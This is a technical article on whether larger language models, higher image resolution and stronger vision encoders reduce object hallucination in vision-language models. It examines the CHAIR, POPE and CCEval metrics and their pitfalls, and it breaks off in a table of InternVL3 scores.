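# Does scaling model size, image resolution and vision encoders reduce object hallucination?

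## What is object hallucination, and which parts of a model can be scaled?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and answers in text. Assistants that describe photographs or answer questions about screenshots use these models. The models sometimes report objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination.

*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from InstructBLIP, an open research model from 2023. InstructBLIP's caption for a photograph of a kitchen sink area mentions two sinks and a dishwasher, then adds "a spoon, a fork, and a knife" near them. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly each object registers in the model's representation of the image. They turned the internal vector for every part of the image, at every layer, into probabilities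 over words, and took the highest probability for the object's name. This was 97.07% for the sink and 0.3% for the knife, so by this measure the knife in the caption is not in the photograph.

Object hallucination predates today's large language models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested the captioning systems of the day on a standard set of photographs and found that 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named at least one absent object. The invented objects were rarely random. For example, systems put a bench under a woman on the phone and a surfboard in the hands of a man on a beach. Furniture made up 20 to 50% of all invented objects, and kitchenware was another common group. Rohrbach and colleagues' measure, CHAIR, counts invented objects in captions. A later test, POPE, uses yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the image.

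Object hallucination, in the strict sense, is a model's statement that an object is in an image when it is not. Attribute errors and relation errors are often called object hallucination too. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the three with an example. Mentioning benches, a fence and clouds that are not in the picture is an object error. Describing blossoms in the picture as pink when they are not is an attribute error. Describing people in the picture as "standing around her, watching" when they are not is a relation error. Bai and colleagues classify wrong counts as attribute errors. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, sets aside number, attributes and position.

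Failing to mention an object that is in the image is also a separate error from hallucination, although *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) includes omissions in its definition. The distinction matters for questions about scale because a change to a model can reduce one error while increasing the other. A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to mention one that isn't there, but it may also omit more.

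### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts in a row. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, write the whole chain as one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\text{answer} = \mathrm{LM}\big([\,F(V(\text{image}))\,;\ \mathrm{embed}(\text{prompt})\,]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the vision encoder, $F$ is the connector and LM is the language model.

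The vision encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives the number of patches as $N = HW/P^2$ for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. With a common patch size of 14 pixels, a 336-pixel square image gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and a 224-pixel one gives 16 × 16 = 256. The encoder outputs one vector, a long list of numbers, for each patch. Its layers mix information between patches, so each vector also includes some information about the area around its patch.

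The connector is a small network that converts these vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of the experiments on this subject, the connector has two layers and processes each vector separately, so 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, which are the image vectors the language model receives. InstructBLIP's connector instead uses a set of learned queries to extract information from the patches, and it passes on fewer tokens.

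Finally, the language model takes the visual tokens and the prompt as input and generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on both the image and the text generated so far. Once a caption contains "sink", "dishwasher" and "utensils", the text alone makes "knife" a likely continuation, even if the image shows no knife. Training does not obviously discourage this, because the loss, $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt})$, rewards a correct word equally whether the model derived it from the pixels or from the preceding words.

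Increasing an image's resolution does not always increase the number of visual tokens. Some models merge patches before the language model receives them, and some cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. The table compares five set-ups. The figures for the last three come from *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026).

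| Set-up | What the encoder receives | Patches | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224-pixel encoder, no merging | one 224-pixel square | 256 | 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | one 336-pixel square | 576 | 576 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | up to 5 separately encoded views | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Gemma 3 | one 896-pixel square | 4,096 | 256 |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | up to 12 tiles of 384 pixels, plus a thumbnail | 9,477 | 3,159 |

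Gemma 3, a Google model, processes sixteen times as many pixels as the set-up in the first row but passes the same number of tokens to its language model. Whether those tokens hold more detail depends on how much detail the merging preserves.

A few models have no separate vision encoder. Fuyu-8B feeds raw image patches through a single linear layer, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes a similar front end adapted from Gemma 4 12B Unified. In these models, only the language model and the image resolution can be scaled.

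### Three things that can grow

The first is the language model, whose size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Typical open models have between 1 billion and 80 billion parameters, while the common "Large" version of the vision encoder has only about 307 million. The language model therefore accounts for nearly all of the size given in a model's name, and a larger model in the same family may use the same encoder. For example, the models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* have 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters but share the same encoder, so comparing them tests only the effect of changing the language model.

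The second part that can be scaled is the input, by using more pixels, more tokens or both. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of patches, so comparing every token with every other takes sixteen times as much computation. An encoder also works best at the image size it was built for. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind LLaVA-1.5, works around this limit by splitting the image into a grid of tiles of the encoder's native size, encoding each tile separately and joining the results. It then adds a shrunken copy of the whole image so that the language model also has the overall layout.

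The third is the vision encoder, which can be "stronger" in several ways. It can have more parameters. It can also be trained differently. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images to their captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. Or a model can use two encoders at once. Karamcheti and colleagues did this by joining the two vectors for each patch end to end, which doubles their length and leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

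In practice, scaling image resolution and scaling the vision encoder overlap. When Liu and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, they also switched to a version of CLIP made for that size, so the pixel count, token count and encoder weights all changed at once.

Scaling is different from improving the training recipe, meaning the choice of data, prompts, training schedule and connector design. New releases usually change both together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Liu and colleagues list their improvements one at a time, with scores on MME, a broad yes/no test of perception. The original LLaVA, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 224-pixel images, scored 809.6. New training data, a clearer instruction about answer format and a better connector raised the score to 1,426.5 without any scaling. Moving to 336-pixel images then added about 24 points,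 and later moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters added about 21. These results show that a change in recipe can easily have a much larger effect than a change in size, but they aren't a fair ranking of causes, because MME covers much more than absent objects and later steps in such a sequence have less left to fix.

The training recipe can also affect hallucination directly. Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained too few of them. On a test like POPE, this habit leads the model to say that many absent objects are present. More suitable data can correct the habit at any model size.

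### Two accounts of the invented knife

Rohrbach and colleagues named two likely causes of object hallucination, and later work still distinguishes between them. The first is a failure to identify what is in the image. The second is the language prior, which is the model's expectation about which objects go together, learned from text and captions, regardless of what the image shows.

They tested whether a hallucinated object came from misreading the image or from word patterns by comparing captions with the predictions of two other models. One system had produced the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. A classifier that saw only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A language model that saw only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl, so the error matched the language model's predictions. Among simplified versions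 of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the text-only predictions.

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the first account, which I will call the perception account. On this account, some training captions name objects that are too small, blurred or hidden for the encoder to pick up. The language model is still trained to produce those words, so it learns to predict them from the other words in the caption. Later, when the image of a kitchen counter is indistinct, the model names objects that are usually found on kitchen counters.

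The rival view, called the prior account, is that the encoder provides adequate evidence but the language model overrides it. *NoLan* (2026) defends this view, arguing that LLaVA-1.5's encoder can detect whether an object is present even when the full model hallucinates.

Both accounts involve the language prior. In the first, it fills in for missing visual information, and in the second, it overrides visual evidence that was available. The accounts therefore differ on whether the visual tokens contain enough information to rule out the knife.

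Much of the usual evidence does not settle whether a model invents an object because it lacks good visual evidence or because its prior overrides that evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that invented objects tend to be ones that often appear alongside the other objects in the description, that the model assigned them low probability as it wrote them, and that they cluster towards the end. Either explanation would produce these patterns. Even the 0.3% for the knife is ambiguous, because the tokens might clearly show a bare counter or might be too unclear for any object to be recognized.

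The associations plainly exist, but showing this is not enough either. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, greyed out everything in a photograph except one object and had LLaVA-1.5 choose among eight kinds of scene. The model picked a scene in which that object occurs in 85.5% of cases.

A better approach is to vary the visual evidence and the expectation separately. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 124 generated scenes, each with one object that is present but out of place and one typical object edited out. One test keeps the image fixed while the prompt pushes harder towards the wrong answer, from "I suspect" through "I believe" to "I am certain". The other keeps the question neutral and crops the image progressively closer to the out-of-place object. When the two were combined in four sizes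 of InternVL2.5, closer crops reduced false denials at every level of prompt pressure, and stronger pressure increased them at every crop, so the two effects are roughly independent.

One caution is that the cropping arm covers only objects that are present but that the model says are absent, which is the reverse of hallucination. Another is that a confident assertion in the prompt differs from an expectation learned from millions of captions. A model might defer to the assertion and still not report nonexistent knives in a picture of a kitchen.

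The perception and prior accounts differ on whether a larger language model should reduce hallucination. On the perception account, it should help little, because it receives the same 576 vectors as the smaller one and cannot recover detail that they lack. The prior account allows for an effect in either direction. A larger model has probably learned a richer set of expectations, which should increase hallucination, but it may also make better use of the visual tokens, which should reduce it. This is a weakness of the prior account, since its defenders could claim either result as support.

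Changing image resolution is a cleaner test of the two accounts. If the perception account is right, higher resolution should reduce hallucination, especially for small or distant objects, but only to the extent that the image tokens preserve the added detail. If the prior account is right, higher resolution should make little difference, because the tokens already contained the information needed to answer correctly.

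The perception account also predicts a gain from any encoder that preserves detail the previous one lost, even at the same resolution and with the same language model, while the prior account predicts almost no gain. If each account explains some of the errors, better images and encoders should remove some of them and then stop helping. Removing the rest would require changing how much the language model relies on the image relative to its prior.

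## How is object hallucination counted, and how can the count mislead about scale?

Testing these predictions requires a measure of how often a model invents objects. Researchers either have the model describe an image and check every object it mentions, or name an object and ask the model whether it is in the image. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders, and either score can change while the model's tendency to invent objects stays the same.

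### CHAIR: checking captions

Rohrbach and colleagues defined CHAIR in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better on both CHAIR-i and CHAIR-s. One system of the time captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects named, the bench, is not in the photograph, so CHAIR-i is 1/3, and CHAIR-s for this single caption is 1. Another system's caption left out the bench and scored 0 on both. Yet the caption with the bench scored better on CIDEr, a standard measure of word overlap with human captions, by 0.87 to 0.54.

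A program checks the model's captions of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators labelled 80 kinds of object and wrote captions. The program splits each of the model's captions into words, makes plurals singular and maps synonyms to the 80 kinds, so "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. Both sources are necessary because COCO has a label only for dining tables, while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. The program ignores objects outside the 80 kinds, so an invented dishwasher doesn't count as a hallucination.

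Captions in 2018 averaged nine words. Newer models write much more if the prompt encourages it, and CHAIR rises with length. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* compared two nearly equivalent prompts, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". The second prompt lengthened the original LLaVA's captions from 64 to 91 words on average, and its CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. For mPLUG-Owl, another open model, average length rose from 36 to 98 words and CHAIR-s from 25.4% to 76.8%. The prompt also changed the order of models, with LLaVA's CHAIR-i slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first prompt (10.5% against 11.1%) and slightly higher under the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

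### POPE: asking about named objects

The same paper introduced POPE as a way around this problem. It uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three of the six concern objects that are present and three concern absent ones. There are three ways to choose the absent objects, which give three sets of 3,000 questions:

- The random set draws them from all the kinds of object that the image lacks.
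- The popular set takes the kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial set takes the kinds that most often appear together with the objects that are in the image. A kitchen without a refrigerator would get a question about a refrigerator.

The adversarial set is the hardest for most models, and it is the one aimed at the language prior.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects for which it answers "yes". F1, the main score, combines the last two:

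$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The yes-rate is the share of questions that the model answers with "yes", which would be 50% for a perfect model. The yes-rate is worth checking first because a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. A model with no ability to tell whether an object is present can therefore get an F1 in the high sixties. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and got an F1 of 67.0%.

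F1 also mixes two errors. Only a "yes" about an absent object is object hallucination in the strict sense, while a "no" about a present object is an omission. Since half of the questions concern absent objects, the hallucination rate follows from two of the published scores:

$$\text{share of absent objects accepted} = 1 - 2 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{recall}$$

The 2023 paper gives mixed evidence that POPE is more reliable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across four wordings of the question, compared with 3.2 points for CHAIR-i across four caption prompts. But all four F1 scores were between 66.7% and 68.7%, about what a model that always answers "yes" would score, so they had little room to vary. The paper also checked whether models' captions mentioned objects for which they had answered "no". InstructBLIP mentioned none of its 1,303 such objects,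 and MiniGPT-4, another open model, mentioned 5 of its 1,445. This is better evidence, although InstructBLIP's captions in that paper averaged only about eight words, which left little room for invented objects.

### CCEval, and where the tests disagree

Zhai and colleagues suspected that models with good POPE scores still invented objects in long descriptions, and they built a test called CCEval to find out. It uses 100 random images from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed object annotations. The model receives the instruction to describe the image in detail. GPT-4 then extracts the objects from the description and matches them against the annotators' list, and any object without a match counts as invented. CHAIR-i and CHAIR-s follow as before. CCEval adds a third number:

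$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

If a test doesn't measure coverage, a model can score well by writing almost nothing. On the ordinary CHAIR test, InstructBLIP had a CHAIR-s of 1.4%, but its captions averaged 2.3 words and named 0.8 objects. On CCEval, where it wrote 108 words and named 8 objects, its CHAIR-s was 72%.

Zhai and colleagues aimed to compare models at about 100 words and 9 objects per caption. They controlled this through the prompt, without a hard limit, and average lengths ranged from 92 to 109 words. The averages were this close because the models had learned detailed captioning from similar data. The table gives their results for four models, all in percent except the number of objects.

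| Model | POPE adversarial: accuracy | POPE adversarial: yes-rate | Ordinary CHAIR-s | Objects per caption (ordinary CHAIR) | CCEval CHAIR-s | CCEval CHAIR-i | CCEval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 57.1 | 86.9 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 72 | 19.7 | 32.7 |
| LLaVA-13B | 63.9 | 77.1 | 60.6 | 7.6 | 79 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Shikra-7B | 82.9 | 46.6 | 59.1 | 7.5 | 83 | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 72.1 | 73.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 72 | 22.3 | 29.8 |

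Shikra, an open model with the same basic structure as LLaVA, is far ahead on POPE but last on CCEval. By the formula above, it answered "yes" for about 14% of the absent objects in the adversarial questions, while LLaVA-7B did so for about 80%. Yet LLaVA-7B's long captions contained no more invented objects than Shikra's. This is probably because LLaVA tends to answer "yes", which severely lowers its POPE score but doesn't affect its captions, since they aren't answers to questions about particular objects.

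The two LLaVA rows show how this can mislead about scale. The 13-billion-parameter model does better than the 7-billion one on POPE, far worse on ordinary CHAIR and slightly worse on CCEval. Its captions in the ordinary CHAIR test named twice as many objects, which probably explains much of that result. In the CCEval comparison, the 7-billion model was also trained on fewer instruction examples, 80,000 against 158,000. A LLaVA-7B trained on 158,000 examples had a CHAIR-s of 82%, slightly worse than the larger model.

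### Longer captions contain more errors

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR-i can be read as the probability that a mentioned object is an invention. Call this probability $p$ and suppose that every mention is an independent chance to go wrong. A caption with $n$ objects then contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 2%, CHAIR-s would be 16.6% for captions that name 9 objects and 30.5% for captions that name 18. A larger model that names twice as many objects with the same reliability would have nearly double the CHAIR-s but the same CHAIR-i.

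At the error rates that CCEval found, a large improvement in reliability can also have almost no effect on CHAIR-s. With $p$ = 20% and 9 objects, 86.6% of captions contain an error. If a larger model halves its error rate to 10% but names 18 objects, the figure falls only to 85.0%.

The formula only approximates real captions. It gives a CHAIR-s of about 87% for LLaVA-7B's CCEval results in the table, but the measured value was 72%. Captions vary in length, and errors probably cluster, with several in one caption and none in another. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues saw signs that one error could lead to another, such as an invented cat leading to an invented chair later in the same sentence.

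Zhai and colleagues found that the two versions of CHAIR can move in opposite directions when the training data changes. They compared LLaVA-7B trained on SVIT, a set of 2.4 million examples, with the version trained on 158,000. The SVIT model's captions averaged 297 words and named 18.1 objects, against 110 words and 9.3 objects for the other model. Its CHAIR-s was higher (87% against 82%), but its CHAIR-i was lower (23.3% against 25.3%). Coverage rose from 33.6% to 47.5%. Multiplying CHAIR-i by the number of objects gives about 4.2 hallucinated objects per caption, up from 2.4. The SVIT model therefore makes more errors per caption but fewer per object named.

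CHAIR-i depends on caption length. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, trained several vision-language models and asked each for both brief and detailed captions of COCO images. The model built on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, named 1.6 objects on average in its brief captions, with a CHAIR-i of 4.5%. Its detailed captions named 6.5 objects on average, with a CHAIR-i of 17.5%, while coverage rose from 59% to 80%. So $p$ depends on the length of the caption as well as on the model. This may be because models name the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later. Even in the nine-word captions of 2018, invented objects came at the sixth word on average.

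A fair comparison of two model sizes therefore needs to use captions of similar length, or at least report CHAIR-i and coverage together. If the larger model has lower CHAIR-i and equal or higher coverage, caption length is unlikely to explain its advantage.

### What 100 captions can show

CCEval's small size limits what it can detect. For a true CHAIR-s of $q$ and $N$ captions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error from the choice of images, is

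$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

for $q$ = 80% and $N$ = 100. That is 4 points for one model and about 5.7 points for the difference between two models, if their errors are independent. The usual threshold of two standard errors would then be a difference of about 11 points. Both models describe the same images, so a paired comparison could be somewhat more sensitive, but it would need the results for each image.

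By this standard, the difference between Shikra's 83% and LLaVA-7B's 72% is borderline. It is safer to conclude that Shikra's 26-point lead on POPE disappears in long captions than that Shikra is the worse model there. The difference between 82% and 79% for the two sizes of LLaVA with equal data could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of 3 points at this level would take about 1,400 captions from each model.

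Other work commonly uses larger samples. *RVSD* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination as the model generates its answer, uses the customary 500 random COCO images for CHAIR, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. A POPE set with 3,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.65 points at 85% accuracy, or somewhat more in practice, because the six questions about each image are not independent. POPE is therefore much more precise than CHAIR, but this doesn't help if yes/no answers are a poor guide to hallucination in captions.

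### Do COCO images and yes/no questions flatter models?

Geigle and colleagues think that yes/no tests on COCO images can be misleading. Most vision-language models are trained on COCO images or on datasets derived from them, so the tests use familiar kinds of photographs and objects. Yes/no questions are also only a proxy for free text, which is what people usually want from these models.

To measure the first effect, they repeated both tests on Objects365, which labels 365 kinds of object, including COCO's 80. Their models' training data had included 400,000 COCO captions. The results below are for the basic version with the Vicuna language model.

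| Test | COCO | Objects365, COCO's 80 kinds | Objects365, the other 285 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE-style adversarial accuracy | 81.4% | 70.8% | 64.1% |

Random guessing would give 50%. In brief captions, CHAIR-i was 3.7% on COCO and 12.4% on Objects365 with all 365 kinds.

Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. The scenes in Objects365 seem to be busier, since the model named slightly more objects there (1.9 against 1.6) but covered half as large a share of the labelled ones. For captions, Geigle and colleagues also replaced exact word matching with a measure of similarity in meaning and set its thresholds on COCO. The drop from 81.4% to 70.8% is harder to attribute to these differences, because it concerns the same 80 kinds of object and doesn't depend on matching captions.

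More recent models show a similar pattern. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, with an existing method for reducing hallucination. Its average POPE accuracy was 90.9% on COCO, 86.9% on A-OKVQA and 83.5% on GQA. Differences in labeling may explain part of this gap. The original A-OKVQA and GQA questions relied on an automatic segmentation program to identify which objects were present. In the POPE paper, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 on COCO fell from 71.4% to 62.7% when the same program was used there.

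Geigle and colleagues partially demonstrate the second objection. They gave some models extra training in linking descriptions to regions of an image. With the Llama-3 language model, this raised adversarial accuracy on COCO from 75.8% to 79.9%, while CHAIR-i in brief COCO captions stayed at 3.8%. But on Objects365, CHAIR-i fell from 14.5% to 12.7%. Across all their language models, the extra training made little consistent difference to either kind of test.

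Moving away from COCO can introduce other counting errors. Geigle and colleagues considered Visual Genome, the source of CCEval's images, but rejected it because its annotators did not label every object in every image. If a model correctly mentions an unlabelled object, that object can be counted as a hallucination. This could hide a benefit of scale, since a model that recognizes more small objects will mention more that the annotators left out.

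### Wrong labels and a low ceiling

COCO's labels contain many errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-check all 500 POPE images. Among the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli. Among the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the annotators had missed someone in the background or behind glass. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions.

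Correcting POPE's labels changed what it shows about scale. Neuhaus and Hein tested four sizes of InternVL2.5, an open model family. The table gives averages over the three question sets, and the last two columns use the corrected labels.

| InternVL2.5 size | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | Absent objects accepted | Present objects accepted (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 89.7% | 91.1% | 13.1% | 97.8% |
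| 26B | 90.1% | 91.3% | 13.9% | 99.0% |
| 38B | 86.9% | 92.1% | 5.1% | 91.0% |
| 78B | 88.7% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 93.4% |

F1 rises with every step in model size when the corrected labels are used. On the original labels, the two smaller models have higher F1 than the larger ones, so someone who saw only those scores might conclude that scale makes hallucination worse. The smaller models answer "yes" more readily, so they got credit for matching "yes" labels that were wrong.

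The fourth column is the most informative because it measures only hallucination. The rate falls by more than two-thirds from the smallest model to the largest, and nearly all of the drop comes between 26 and 38 billion parameters. The drop also appears with the original labels, where the average number of absent objects that the models said were present fell from 204 to 64 out of 1,500, although the F1 scores did not reveal it. The two larger models also deny more objects that are present, so part of the drop reflects greater caution. Size may not be the cause, since models in one family can differ in other parts too.

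Wrong labels also limit how high a good model can score. Given the error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found, a model that answered every clear question correctly and agreed with COCO's annotators on half of the ambiguous ones would be marked about 91.4% accurate on the random set, 89.5% on the popular set and 89.0% on the adversarial set under the original labels.

Current models have reached this level. In 2023, the best adversarial accuracy in the POPE paper was InstructBLIP's 74.4%. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), a paper on speeding up models that zoom into images, reports 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% on the three sets for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters. DeepEyes-7B, a larger model from a different family, scores 89.5%, 88.3% and 87.3% without its zoom tool. These scores leave so little room for improvement that the original POPE can hardly show a benefit from going beyond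 2 billion parameters, even if one exists.

Corrected labels help, and some newer work uses them, including *Mask What Matters* (2026). But they still leave little room for scores to improve. The best adversarial F1 in Neuhaus and Hein's tests was already 93.1%, and they recommend adding tests with absent objects that are harder to rule out. Because some papers use the original labels and others use the corrected ones, POPE scores may not be comparable across papers.

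Such comparisons can also mislead because of how the evaluation code reads the answer. Some code compares the model's internal scores for a "yes" token and a "no" token instead of reading the word the model writes. A vocabulary can contain several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026, *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always answered with the capitalized forms that include a leading space. Code that compared the lower-case forms without the space gave an adversarial F1 of 76.1%, while including the forms the model uses gave 82.2% for the same answers. The wrong tokens also made the yes-rate appear to be 76% when it was 45%.

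Jayakumar and Thilak also found that six papers had published baseline scores for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, ranging from 73.5% to 82.1% on the adversarial set. None of the papers explains how it read the answers, so differences in the prompt or numerical precision could equally account for the spread. A gap of several points between a small model in one paper and a large model in another is therefore weak evidence about size. Comparisons between model families carry the greatest risk, because each family has its own vocabulary. In Jayakumar and Thilak's test, Qwen2-VL-7B had an F1 of zero with LLaVA's token numbers and 84.6% with the right ones.

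## Does a larger language model reduce it?

A larger language model seems to reduce object hallucination on yes/no questions, at least up to a point, but the benefit in long descriptions is smaller and much less certain. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that replace the language model and change little else.

### Replacing only the language model

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA with language models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on the same data. They also compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP. All figures in the table are percentages. The third column uses the formula for absent objects from the discussion of POPE above.

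| Model | POPE adversarial: accuracy | POPE adversarial: absent objects accepted | CCEval CHAIR-s | CCEval CHAIR-i | CCEval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 58.5 | 76.1 | 82 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-13B | 63.9 | 63.2 | 79 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-33B | 66.3 | 58.4 | 82 | 21.8 | 31.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 72.1 | 50.9 | 72 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 74.0 | 44.4 | 64 | 16.7 | 33.6 |

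The LLaVA-7B in the table is the version trained on 158,000 examples, the right match for the larger models. In their comparison by size, Zhai and colleagues report LLaVA-7B's adversarial accuracy as 57.1%, but that number seems to belong to the version trained on 80,000 examples.

On POPE, LLaVA clearly improved with size. The share of absent objects it accepted fell from 76% to 58%, while the share of present objects it accepted fell only from 93% to 91%. The larger models were therefore better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to answer "no". With 3,000 questions, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 1.2 points. The gain from 7 to 13 billion parameters (5.4 points) is much larger than this error, but the gain from 13 to 33 billion (2.4 points) is borderline. On the random question set, the two larger models scored about the same, at 78.5% and 78.1%. Even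 the largest model said "yes" to more than half of the absent objects in the adversarial set.

InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 80.5% on the popular set. It improved least on the adversarial set, which targets the language prior. Accuracy there rose only from 72.1% to 74.0%, which is within sampling error. The larger model accepted fewer absent objects on that set, but it also denied more objects that were present.

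The caption results are harder to read. LLaVA's CHAIR-s went from 82% to 79% and back to 82%, and with 100 captions per model these differences mean nothing. InstructBLIP's drop from 72% to 64% is only about 1.2 standard errors. CHAIR-i is more informative because each model mentioned 800 to 930 objects in its 100 captions. If every mention were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between the smallest and largest LLaVA would be

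$$\sqrt{\frac{0.253 \times 0.747}{931} + \frac{0.218 \times 0.782}{907}} \approx 0.02$$

or 2 points. LLaVA's fall of 3.5 points is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. It also came with a fall in coverage, so the 33-billion-parameter model may have avoided some errors by naming fewer of the objects that were there.

InstructBLIP's CHAIR-i fell by 5.6 points, which works out at about 1.3 invented objects per caption, down from 1.8. The fall is 2.8 standard errors. Errors cluster within captions, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the fall would still just about reach the significance threshold if clustering doubled the variance. Coverage rose from 29.8% to 33.6% and both models named about 8 objects per caption, as you would expect from a real improvement.

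Zhai and colleagues concluded that the language model is not a primary factor in reducing hallucination. That seems right for LLaVA's captions, and it is roughly what the perception account predicts. The POPE results fit less well, because LLaVA-13B rejected many more absent objects than LLaVA-7B did with the same kind of visual input. The smaller model had apparently not made full use of its input.

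It isn't clear why InstructBLIP's captions improved more than LLaVA's. One difference is that InstructBLIP's instruction training changes only the connector, while LLaVA's also changes the language model. If training on captions that name barely visible objects teaches a language model to guess, LLaVA's language models would learn to do so at every size. But two sizes of one model are too few to test this.

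### Example captions in the prompt

In another early comparison, *Beyond Task Performance*, Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) tested how ten open models captioned COCO photographs. The models included the 9- and 80-billion-parameter versions of IDEFICS, which share a vision encoder and differ mainly in their language models, of 7 and 65 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of captioned example images before the test image in the prompt.

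Such examples made captions more like human ones, but hallucination tended to rise with more than four. OpenFlamingo-9B, another open model, had a CHAIR-s of 5.0% with 4 examples and 9.0% with 32. Shukor and colleagues report that this effect was weaker in IDEFICS-80B and strongest in small models.

The results for IDEFICS-9B weaken the case that size was the reason. Its CHAIR-s was 9.4% with 4 examples and 9.6% with 32, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Because the smaller IDEFICS also showed almost no increase, the contrast may have more to do with model family than with size, as IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo had different training data.

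Other changes had much larger effects in the same experiment. A version of IDEFICS-9B that was instruction-tuned with all parameters trainable had a CHAIR-s of 3.8% with 4 examples, against 9.4% for the original. Prompt format mattered even more. The original IDEFICS-9B had a CHAIR-s of 5.0% with no examples, but 31.4% with two example captions shown without their images. Presumably such a prompt encourages the model to write a caption without relying much on the image.

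### The best case for scale

Developers often release a model in several sizes and publish test scores for each. *InternVL3* (2025) and *InternVL3.5* (2025), the reports on two generations of an open model family, contain the longest series of such scores and also include scores for the Qwen and Gemma families.

The reports group several tests under hallucination, but *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the InternVL2.5 report, makes clear that these tests measure different things. POPE is the test for object hallucination. HallusionBench uses yes/no questions meant to expose errors from prior knowledge and visual illusions, and its score combines ordinary accuracy with stricter measures that require every answer in a group of related questions to be right. CRPE uses multiple-choice questions about relations between objects.

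The table gives scores in percent. In the name of a mixture-of-experts model, such as 241B-A28B, the first number is the total parameters in billions and the second is how many billion the model uses for each token.

| Model | POPE | HallusionBench | CRPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 90.7 | 41.4 | 64.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 89.6 | 42.5 | 71.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.1 | 49.9 | 76.3 |
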